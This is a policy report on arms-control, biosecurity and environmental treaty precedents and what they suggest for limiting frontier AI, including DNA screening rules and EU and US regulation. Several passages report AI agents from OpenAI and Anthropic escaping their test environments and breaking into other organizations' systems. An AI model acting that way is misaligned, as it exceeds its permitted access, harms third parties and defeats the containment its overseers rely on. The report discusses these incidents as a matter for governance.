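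Investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for gas attacks, and Russia then used its veto to end their joint investigation. In 2018 the OPCW's members responded by voting, over Russia's objections, to let the organization name culprits itself. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, which was a mild punishment for the attacks. Bashar al-Assad remained in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024, and the new government has since worked with the inspectors.

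Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile of chemical weapons in September 2017. Less than six months later, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury with a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, but Russia denies responsibility. The convention's lists did not name that family of chemicals until members added it in 2019.

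Neither treaty stopped a determined government. But inspectors confirmed the destruction of an enormous quantity of chemical weapons, and laboratory evidence made Syria's denials of its chemical attacks much harder to sustain than the Soviet Union's claim that bad meat had caused its anthrax outbreak. Some of the chemical treaty's advantage is that tonnes of nerve agent are easier to find than a freezer full of microbes. The inspectors also depended on other governments to act on their findings, and those governments often could not agree.

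### The pause at Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium, but he postponed the experiment because colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking biologists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment until they could discuss the risks, and as far as anyone knows, everybody did.

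About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975. They replaced the pause with rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments, such as better-sealed laboratories or weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the lab. They also agreed that nobody should do the most dangerous experiments with the methods then available. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into official guidelines in 1976.

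Conditions for the pause were unusually good. Few laboratories could do the work, many of the leading scientists knew one another, and most depended on public funders who could withdraw their grants. The pause lasted only about seven months and had a clear end, the conference. It delayed the scientists' work somewhat but cost them very little money, since Genentech, the first company founded to exploit the technique, did not exist until 1976.

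Restraint became harder once there was money to be made. In 1977, scientists in San Francisco who were racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of DNA that the authorities had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material. The federal guidelines did not bind private companies, though most said they would follow them, and bills to extend them to everyone failed in Congress. The government gradually loosened the guidelines as evidence suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated, so nobody had to follow strict limits for decades while rivals profited.

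Asilomar's organizers left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended the conference while their government was preparing to use the new genetic engineering techniques in its secret weapons program. The scientific consensus on laboratory safety did not restrain that program.

A single scientist can also ignore a consensus. In 2015, the organizers of an international summit on gene editing said it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited babies until the safety problems had been solved and society broadly agreed. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui did it anyway and announced the birth of twins in 2018. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously, but only the state had the power to imprison him, and a Chinese court did so.

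### Companies that check DNA orders

A laboratory can send a genetic sequence to a company and receive the DNA by mail. Someone could order material for a biological weapon this way, so many companies compare each order with the genes of dangerous pathogens and toxins. They also check that the customer is real and has a legitimate reason to want the DNA. If something looks wrong, they can ask questions, refuse the order or report it.

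Companies began to explore screening about 20 years ago, partly so that any later government rules would be sensible, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. Five of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* reports that the consortium now has 36 members with about 80% of the world market. That share may be out of date, because the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* cites 80% as the consortium's estimate from 2017.

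Screening looks much less common when measured by the number of companies instead of sales. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Both figures could be right, since a few large companies do most of the business and some of the others may screen without advertising it, but a terrorist could still order from a small supplier.

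*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological security. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened, 90% of those did it well, and a malicious buyer picked a supplier at random, the chance of stopping the order would be 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If the buyer knew which suppliers did not screen, the chance would be zero. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants to make it hard for buyers to find out which suppliers might let an order through.

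Competition makes the gap hard to close. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) calls the cost of screening modest, but says that some companies skip it to save money and that this gives them a market advantage. Careful companies also lose customers who want fast delivery and few questions. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* adds that no agreed way exists to verify that a supplier screens effectively, so a careless company can claim that it does.

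### From voluntary screening to law

No major market yet requires screening of every synthetic DNA order, although several governments are trying to introduce such a rule. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy that requires anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must use government-tested screening software, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also requires machines that print DNA in a customer's own laboratory to refuse any job the software has not authorized. Buyers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

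The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not cover privately funded research. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the private sector.

The European Union is considering a law that would make screening compulsory for all companies that make or sell synthetic DNA there, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. They add that a similar bill in New Zealand has stalled over an unrelated dispute about genetically modified organisms, and that China has no national screening rules, although some of its largest suppliers belong to the consortium. Britain has had voluntary guidance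 since 2024, and ministers there are now considering a law, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

Many of the companies want to be regulated. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for compulsory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). A law would force the manufacturers' careless competitors to bear the same costs. Mehta and Hopkins warn that it could also entrench the largest companies, which can afford compliance more easily, so the industry's support is partly self-interested.

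A law in one large market may greatly reduce the risk without any treaty. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30% to 40% of synthetic DNA purchases. If American law required screening, foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell to these buyers, so the law could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders. A buyer could still go to a supplier that sells nothing to Americans, and closing that gap would require other governments to act.

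### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules can come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their proteins from the left-handed form and their DNA from the right-handed one. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. No one has made one. If someone did, immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognize it, and it could then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

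In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt to efforts to create mirror bacteria and published a 299-page report on the dangers (Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*). Some had worked towards mirror life themselves before deciding against it. The scientists do not believe anyone is pursuing mirror bacteria now, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

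Since that warning, a UNESCO ethics committee has recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have said they will not pay for work aimed at creating mirror organisms, ECOticias reports. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes an international code of conduct, with voluntary promises from scientists and funders, as a step towards government action.

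Scientists give up fairly little by agreeing to this. The warning doesn't cover most research on individual mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs because they seem to last longer in the body. At a debate in Geneva, Gérard Escher, an adviser to a science diplomacy foundation, argued for narrow red lines of this kind over sweeping global frameworks (GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026)). A narrow rule is easier to accept, but it allows people to keep developing the components of mirror life. According to BBC Science Focus, the UN's scientific advisers concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life is growing because laboratories have already built several of these components.

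The agreement is only two years old, and nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in that time. The harder test will come if the last step becomes cheap enough for a single laboratory to take. Governments have not yet prepared much for that. A new American policy on risky research treats some categories as too dangerous to pursue, but the examples the head of the National Institutes of Health gave were certain experiments that make pathogens more dangerous and foreign research without proper oversight (Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026)).

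### When voluntary restraint held

The physicists' attempt to keep uranium research secret in 1939 belongs in the same comparison:

| Attempt | Who had to agree | What they gave up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium secrecy, 1939 | A few laboratories | Prompt credit, and perhaps funding | Failed when one team refused |
| Asilomar, 1974–75 | A small field of biologists | About seven months of some experiments | Held, then became a condition of public funding |
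| DNA screening, since the 2000s | More than 700 suppliers | A modest cost and some customers | Large companies joined, many others did not |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | The few groups able to work towards it | A distant and speculative project | Has held so far |

Restraint is easier in a small group, but the uranium case shows that the members must also agree about the danger. The biologists at Asilomar mostly agreed that it was worth a delay, whereas Joliot's team in Paris did not think a bomb was close. Cost matters too, even when it is low. Screening DNA is cheap, and the danger is widely accepted. The leading companies have supported screening for well over a decade, yet they still want a law because competitors that don't screen can undercut them.

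There are far fewer frontier AI companies than DNA suppliers, which should make it easier for them to agree. But an AI company that slowed down could lose billions of dollars and fall behind its rivals, and the companies disagree about how dangerous their next models will be. Some of their safety promises already depend on what rivals do. Asilomar is therefore a better precedent for a short pause with a fixed end than for a permanent limit on the industry's main product.

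## How often do treaties work, and does that record carry over to AI?

The treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons are famous, which makes them a poor guide to how treaties usually turn out. Countries have made more than 250,000 treaties. If most of them work, a treaty on AI deserves some benefit of the doubt, but if most fail, its supporters have to explain why theirs would be different.

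### Counting the results

Most treaties fail, according to the first study to combine the evidence, which Poirier, Hoffman and their colleagues published in 2022. Poirier and Hoffman summarize it in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* reports that the team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties among three or more countries. Only 82 gave enough detail to combine, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

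Trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects their drafters intended. As groups, treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect in the intended direction. Among a few perverse results, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labor, while the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which covers customs duties, was associated with less. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and then face few consequences for ignoring them.

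Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature that seemed to help. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no detectable difference. This weakens the case for starting with shared incident reports and building from there. Transparency ought to help a lot in an assurance game, where each side holds back once it can see the other doing so. Either few of these treaties dealt with such a situation, or their transparency rules revealed too little to reassure anyone.

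Treaties among fewer than about five countries also seem to achieve more than those with very large memberships, Poirier told Nautilus. One likely reason is that when many governments must agree, negotiators weaken the text until every government can accept it.

The study's conclusion is somewhat harsher than its evidence supports. To combine research on subjects as different as tariffs and torture, the study converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). An improvement of 10 percentage points with a standard error of 5 scores 2, and so does an improvement of 1 point with a standard error of 0.5. The average score therefore shows how reliably researchers can detect an effect, but not how large it is. Some treaties are also nearly impossible to study by comparing members with non-members. Every UN member except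 the United States has joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which leaves almost no non-members for comparison.

For AI, the bigger limitation is that the study left out treaties between two countries. It therefore doesn't directly cover the main missile treaties between Washington and Moscow, or the sort of agreement that the United States and China might make. The better results of small groups are encouraging for such an agreement, but they are only weak evidence that it would work.

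### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty stop anyone?

Researchers have also tried to measure whether joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes a country less likely to seek nuclear weapons. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that 6 of 13 statistical studies found less proliferation among members. The other 7 found mixed results or no clear relationship.

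Countries choose whether to join a treaty, so comparing members with non-members can make even a useless treaty look effective. Suppose that 20 out of 100 countries want a bomb and 80 don't. All 80 join the treaty, since they don't want a bomb anyway, and so do five of the 20. If the treaty has no effect, every country that wants a bomb will still pursue one. That would be 5 of the 85 members, or about 6%, compared with all 15 non-members.

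Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then compared members with non-members that were very similar on this and other measures. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a member.

CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far and says a hidden factor would have to be quite powerful to reverse it. But researchers can match countries only on what they can observe, and a government that secretly wants a bomb has strong reason to hide it. Few countries have built a bomb, and the start and end dates of some programs are uncertain, so recoding a handful of cases can also change a study's result. CSIS concludes that the question may have no statistical answer.

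The same article describes a way for a treaty to work even if every country that joins already intends to comply. A government with no interest in a bomb signs, and later loses power to leaders who want one. The new leaders can withdraw, but throwing out the inspectors would reveal their plans and invite sanctions or an attack. A cautious government might use an AI treaty in the same way, to make it harder for a less cautious successor to rejoin the race.

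### Easy promises

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, extend the problem of selection to treaties in general. They were replying to scholars who had noticed that states keep most of their agreements even though punishment is rare. Those scholars attributed most violations to vague wording, governments that lack the means to comply, or social and economic changes that nobody controls, so they recommended advice, money and discussion over threats.

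This reasoning overlooks the possibility that states keep their promises because they promise only what they were going to do anyway. Downs and colleagues compare it to a school board member's conclusion that rehearsals are useless. She supports cutting them, and at concerts she hears no more mistakes in her district than in one that rehearses as much as ever. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music.

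In the paper, a treaty's depth is the gap between what it requires and what states would have done without it. States gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so deterring them takes a harsher punishment. In the paper's main example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each can punish the other's cheating by raising its own tariffs again for a while. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if the punishment lasts two periods. Even if the punishment lasts forever, the deepest cut that can hold is about 37%, because beyond that point a country gains more right away by cheating than it loses in future cooperation.

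Cold War arms control fits this account fairly well. In 1972 the superpowers froze their land-based missile launchers at existing numbers, while the United States was building no new ones, and both kept the right to add missiles on submarines. Their next agreement, in 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70% by 1985. Neither side had to give up much that it had planned. The missile cuts of the late 1980s and early 1990s went deeper, but Downs and colleagues suspect that the Soviet Union's decline would have produced some of them anyway.

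When governments cut trade barriers more deeply in the 1990s, they also ended an accused country's power to veto its own punishment. In the World Trade Organization, retaliation goes ahead unless every member agrees to block it. The 2022 study found that trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement clauses, but this doesn't necessarily mean the threat of punishment is unimportant, because a country can usually hurt a trading partner by raising its own tariffs, whatever the treaty provides.

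The selection argument can be taken too far, because a treaty can matter even when it records what both governments already wanted. Two governments in an assurance game both prefer mutual restraint, but they might race without a treaty. Argentina and Brazil had already moved away from their nuclear rivalry when they agreed to inspect each other, and the inspections were still useful.

The argument does mean that success with a modest AI agreement would be weak evidence that a demanding one would work. Governments could share incident reports for years without a violation, because nobody gains much by cheating. A ban on superintelligence would demand about as much of a government as a treaty can, at least if that government expected to win the race safely.

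### When weapons limits have held

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, looks for patterns in attempts to limit weapons, from the crossbow to the cluster bomb. It counts an attempt as a success if states restrained themselves, with or without a signed agreement. Most of the time states compete in weapons without limits, and even the best agreements have violators.

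Governments first have to want the limit. Scharre and Lamberth say they weigh a weapon's military value against its horribleness, which includes needless suffering, indiscriminate killing, and threats to stability or to the political order. Military value matters most. Governments gave up weapons whose fragments don't show up on X-rays because such fragments disable a soldier no better than ordinary ones and only make the wound harder to treat. CNAS's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites the contrast between nuclear and chemical weapons as the best illustration. Nuclear weapons are far more destructive, but chemical weapons are the ones nearly every government has renounced, and armies can do without them more easily.

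The limit also has to be practicable, which according to Scharre and Lamberth depends on four things:

1. **A clear line.** "No gas" is clear, and the main European armies kept to it on the battlefields of the Second World War although they had large stocks. A rule against bombing civilians is harder to apply when factories stand next to houses. Early restraint broke down in 1940 after German bombers hit London, apparently by mistake, and Britain bombed Berlin in reply.
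2. **The ability to comply.** Between the wars, governments agreed that a submarine must get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking it. But a submarine had no room for them and was an easy target on the surface. The United States ordered its submarines to ignore the rule within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.
3. **Verification.** This can mean inspectors, but a country's own satellites and spies are sometimes enough.
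4. **Few countries.** An agreement is easier when only a handful of states have the weapon or could soon get it.

Scharre and Lamberth argue that armies hold back in wartime mainly because they fear the enemy will retaliate in kind, and much less because of foreign disapproval.

The paper builds on the work of two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both think a weapon's effectiveness is probably the biggest obstacle to limiting it. Watts adds that powerful states have often tried to suppress weapons that could upset the balance of power, but have rarely succeeded. Crootof finds that narrow bans work better than broad ones, and that public campaigns may help but are far from decisive.

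Anyone who draws up such a list knows how each case ended, and so may decide that a weapon had little military value because armies gave it up. A weapon's value can also change. More than 160 countries joined the 1997 ban on antipersonnel landmines, but Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have left it since 2025.

### Battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were spending enormous sums competing to build battleships. In Washington in 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to scrap many of their big ships and, with a few exceptions, to stop building battleships for ten years. The treaty capped the total weight of each country's battleships at 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 for France and Italy. No new battleship could weigh more than 35,000 tons.

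Conditions favored the Washington Naval Treaty. It needed only five countries, its limits were numerical, and every government wanted to save money. The navies did scrap dozens of ships, but the treaty provided for no inspectors or penalties, and individual ships got bigger. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, though the US Navy claimed that another clause allowed the extra weight. Vague wording explains some violations, but it can't explain why a Japanese cruiser and an Italian one were, as Downs and colleagues report, each 20% heavier than announced.

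Japan cheated the most. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations and, for domestic political reasons, did little about the ones it knew of or suspected. Better detection would not have helped much unless someone was prepared to respond.

Competition also moved to ships that the treaty did not fully cover. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies built more of them until another treaty capped the number in 1930. Many Japanese officers resented their country's smaller share. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave, and from 1937 it was free to build what it liked. The treaty had restrained battleship building for about fourteen years, which is a respectable result, but the restraint ended when one of the main rivals no longer wanted it.

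### Refrigerators and spray cans

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of a treaty that worked. It covers chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, led the industry in opposing regulation. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but world production was growing again by 1985, when British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

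American CFC producers switched to supporting international limits in 1986 because they expected stricter American rules that would bind them but not their European competitors. DuPont also said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and a large company with a strong research department could expect to profit from the more expensive replacements.

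In September 1987, two dozen countries signed a protocol to cut CFC use by half before the end of the century. DuPont still opposed a complete phase-out in early March 1988. Later that month, a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was thinning over the northern hemisphere too, and the company promised to stop making CFCs. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to a full phase-out by 2000, and two years later rich countries brought the deadline forward to 1996.

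The treaty restricted trade with countries that had not joined. Members stopped importing CFCs from these countries, then stopped exporting CFCs to them, and also restricted imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A manufacturer could not escape the rules by moving to a country outside the treaty and shipping its goods back. An outsider loses little when few countries belong to such a treaty, but staying out becomes expensive once the biggest markets have joined. Countries that met the limits without joining could be exempted from the restrictions. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change. China and India joined soon afterwards, and eventually every country did. Members have since phased out almost 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the treaty covers.

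Downs and colleagues are more skeptical. They cite economists who argued that the original protocol merely wrote down cuts that polluters were already prepared to make, and they point out that most of the early cuts came before ratification. This criticism is reasonable for the 1987 version but weaker for the later phase-out, which went much further. Companies may also have cut early because they expected the treaty. Poirier and Hoffman report that studies generally find larger effects when governments sign a treaty than when it takes legal force. That could mean negotiations change behavior, or that governments sign when they are about to change anyway.

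The protocol has also survived serious cheating. Emissions of one banned CFC began to rise around 2012, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China using air measurements from South Korea and Japan. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

Cheating on battleship limits gave a country a military advantage over its rivals, while cheating on the Montreal Protocol's CFC limits only saved it some money. An AI treaty could resemble either case. Governments that see frontier AI as the key to military superiority will behave more like the admirals of the 1930s, but if they see it mainly as a hazardous industrial product, the Montreal Protocol is a useful model.

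### What nuclear history can teach about AI

Most people who look for precedents turn to nuclear weapons first. Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI, and found that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. One use is to borrow concepts, as when mutual assured destruction inspired a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rival powers would deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage the computers needed to achieve it.

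The nuclear comparison can also serve as a warning. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, and argues that even equally strict secrecy would not keep rival AI teams far behind. With rivals that close, a leader that planned to do its safety research just before reaching powerful AI would have little time for it. The comparison can also lend credibility to ambitious ideas. One group of researchers has revived the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control, arguing that new technologies may demand solutions of similar scope, though they concede that the idea has no modern precedent.

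Hatz makes a good case that comparing AI with nuclear weapons helps people think, but this is a modest claim, since a comparison can help by showing that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The 43 works also can't show what experts in general think of the comparison, because Hatz included only those that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear case and discussed it in enough depth. Several of the works warn that we have only one history of nuclear weapons and can't rerun it.

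Fujimoto and Benz defend the comparison more directly. They chose it because the stakes are similar, the AI community already knows the basic ideas, and no other field has such a long record of hostile superpowers building verifiable agreements. But they don't think existing arms control is ready for AI, and they suggest that the time for it may not have come. For now, they favor confidence-building measures, in which states share information without accepting limits. The 2022 study gives some reason to doubt that transparency alone will achieve much.

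### How AI differs from weapons

CNAS compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which have countless civilian uses. No government would ban it outright, and Scharre and Lamberth think even a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible. But chemistry also has countless civilian uses, and the Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this by listing particular chemicals. An AI treaty could similarly cover particular uses or only the largest training runs. The harder problem is that a single frontier model has many abilities at once, so a model that helps design a vaccine may also help design a pathogen.

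Governments built the first nuclear weapons, but companies lead the development of AI. Fujimoto and Benz worry that companies competing for advantage may undervalue national interests. The Montreal Protocol suggests that private ownership isn't an obstacle in itself, and can even help if the companies decide they want a rule. But AI companies would have more to give up, because frontier models are nearly the whole of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business, while CFCs were a small part of DuPont's. Superintelligence also has no obvious substitute. The closest may be narrower systems that do particular jobs very well, and companies would probably accept a limit more readily if they could keep selling those.

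AI is also harder to observe. Treaty inspectors have relied on physical measurements that experts from both sides could check, and Fujimoto and Benz point out that nobody has an equivalent way to show that an AI system will not do something harmful. Mauricio Baker, in a work that Hatz reviews, argues that a treaty focused on chips instead of software might reduce the difficulty to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before. Others reply that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that a trained model, unlike a nuclear weapon, can be copied by anyone once its developer has released it.

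AI also changes faster than nuclear weapons, which developed over decades, so a treaty might limit the wrong thing by the time it took effect. The Montreal Protocol offers a partial solution. Its members can tighten the schedule for a listed chemical by a vote that binds all of them, without a new round of ratification, which is how they turned the original 50% cut into a complete phase-out. An AI treaty could likewise let its members vote to lower a cap on training compute as training methods improved. Diplomats can also work quickly when governments want a result. The formal negotiations for the Montreal Protocol, in 1986 and 1987, took about nine months.

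The most important difference may be that people disagree about how dangerous AI is. After Hiroshima nobody doubted what an atomic bomb could do, and nothing comparable has happened with AI. Governments don't always wait for certainty. They signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, but the hole had already been observed and the remedy was fairly cheap.

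### Scoring an AI treaty

The table applies the conditions to a demanding agreement, a cap on the most capable AI models. It adds a row for penalties because of the findings on enforcement.

| Condition | Washington Naval Treaty | Montreal Protocol | Cap on the most capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low value of what states give up | Poor, but a cap saved money | Good once substitutes were coming | Poor, unless governments think they could not control the result |
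| Shared view of the danger | Fairly good at first | Good by 1988 | Poor |
| Clear line | Good | Good | Mixed, since compute is countable but measures danger badly |
| Ability to comply | Good | Good, with time and money | Good for a limit on training |
| Verification | Poor for the weight of ships | Fairly good | Untested |
| Few countries needed | Good | Poor, but trade measures helped | Good now, worse as costs fall |
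| Penalties | None | Trade restrictions | Possible, through access to chips |

The first row matters most, and AI's score on it depends on the danger being considered. A government gives up little military value by not building a superintelligence it expects to lose control of. But if it trusts its own scientists to control one, it may be giving up more military value than any past weapon has offered.

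A treaty against misuse has better prospects. A government gives up very little by requiring that publicly available models refuse to help make biological weapons, since it doesn't want terrorists to have them either. A treaty against using AI for war and coercion between states has the worst prospects, because the capabilities that make AI useful to a state are the same ones that make it dangerous to others. Some narrow limits on military AI may still be possible. For example, a rule that only a human may order a nuclear launch is clear, and a government that doubts the reliability of AI loses little by accepting it, although a rival would find it very hard to check compliance.

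The submarine rule suggests also judging possible AI treaties by whether governments and companies are able to keep them. A ban on training runs above a certain size is cruder than a promise that AI systems will never break out of their test environments, but keeping it requires only a decision not to start such runs. Preventing every breakout requires a skill that the leading companies don't yet have, as their accidents in 2026 showed.

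Even sharing safety methods, which benefits both sides, can be difficult. Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing information about complex safety technologies takes close technical contact and a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing its secrets. A method for making a frontier model safe could easily reveal how its developer built it.

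AI is easier to control in one respect than most of the weapons that Scharre and Lamberth discuss, because countries outside an agreement would depend on chips that few countries can supply. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, also included in Hatz's review, borrows from the nuclear bargain and, in effect, the Montreal Protocol. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely, and together restrict the supply of chips and other essential inputs to countries that stayed out. This restriction should work well against countries that have to import their chips, but much less well against those that can make their own.

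## Could one country's laws do the job without a treaty?

Without a treaty, the United States could still regulate its own AI companies and put pressure on countries that depend on foreign chips by restricting the chips it lets them buy. If this worked, it would avoid having to either trust the companies or persuade the whole world.

### Why one country might be enough

The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which are all American, so a single legislature could bind them. Their chips depend on a few American allies. Factories in Taiwan make most of the best chips, South Korean firms supply much of the memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. The United States also claims authority over exports of many foreign-made chips if their makers used American technology.

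A country or bloc with a large market can also influence companies abroad. A foreign company that wants European customers has to follow European law. Similarly, foreign DNA suppliers would have to screen their orders if American law required it of anyone selling to American buyers.

A national law can be useful without covering every developer. If four of the five developers in the earlier example were American, a single US law could cut the yearly risk from 9.6% to 2.8%, provided the fifth didn't become more reckless in response. Most of the remaining risk would come from that fifth developer, which the law couldn't reach.

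### Europe's powers

The EU's AI Act has special rules for the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, and restrict a model's access to the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

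A 3% fine may not be enough to deter a company. In the earlier example, skipping some tests was worth $10 billion to a $1 trillion company. The maximum fine would exceed that gain only if the company's yearly sales were above $333 billion. Losing access to European customers would deter most companies more.

The Commission first used these powers after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and broke into other organizations' systems. In October it asked both companies for more information, including whether the agents had affected any organizations in the EU. It may open formal investigations in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A formal investigation would therefore start at least five months after OpenAI disclosed its incident in July.

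The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but lawyers dispute that the law reaches that far (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). If the lawyers are right, the law has a gap where loss of control is most likely to begin, since a company could lose control of a system it never meant to sell. Even if they are wrong, the Commission can't stop a training run in Texas. It can only threaten the company's European business, and a company that thought it was close to superintelligence might accept losing it.

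### What the United States could do

The American government has authority over the laboratories themselves, and it has already taken models offline. Government action made two of the most capable American models, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). Jacob Helberg, who designed an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, said the government had restricted foreign access to keep infrastructure safe (The Star, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*, 2026). It lifted the restrictions after Anthropic added safeguards. One government can evidently act against a model within weeks. But export controls are a crude way to do it, since officials designed them to keep technology from foreigners, and a model can be just as dangerous when Americans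 use it.

The same month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a purpose-built system in which the government would regulate frontier models much as it regulates airplanes. Approved outside testers would check each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Amodei adds that the most powerful systems may soon look more like nuclear materials than airplanes, and would then need stricter rules.

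The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. These developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. The thresholds would exempt small companies, including any that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. Anthropic expects the computing power needed for such a model to fall, so it wants the government to review the criteria every year.

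The June plan dealt mainly with releases, but the agents escaped before anyone had released them. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons to slow AI development. One was OpenAI's incident, and the other was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors. By November he wanted the government to be able to block internal training and deployment as well, and he proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

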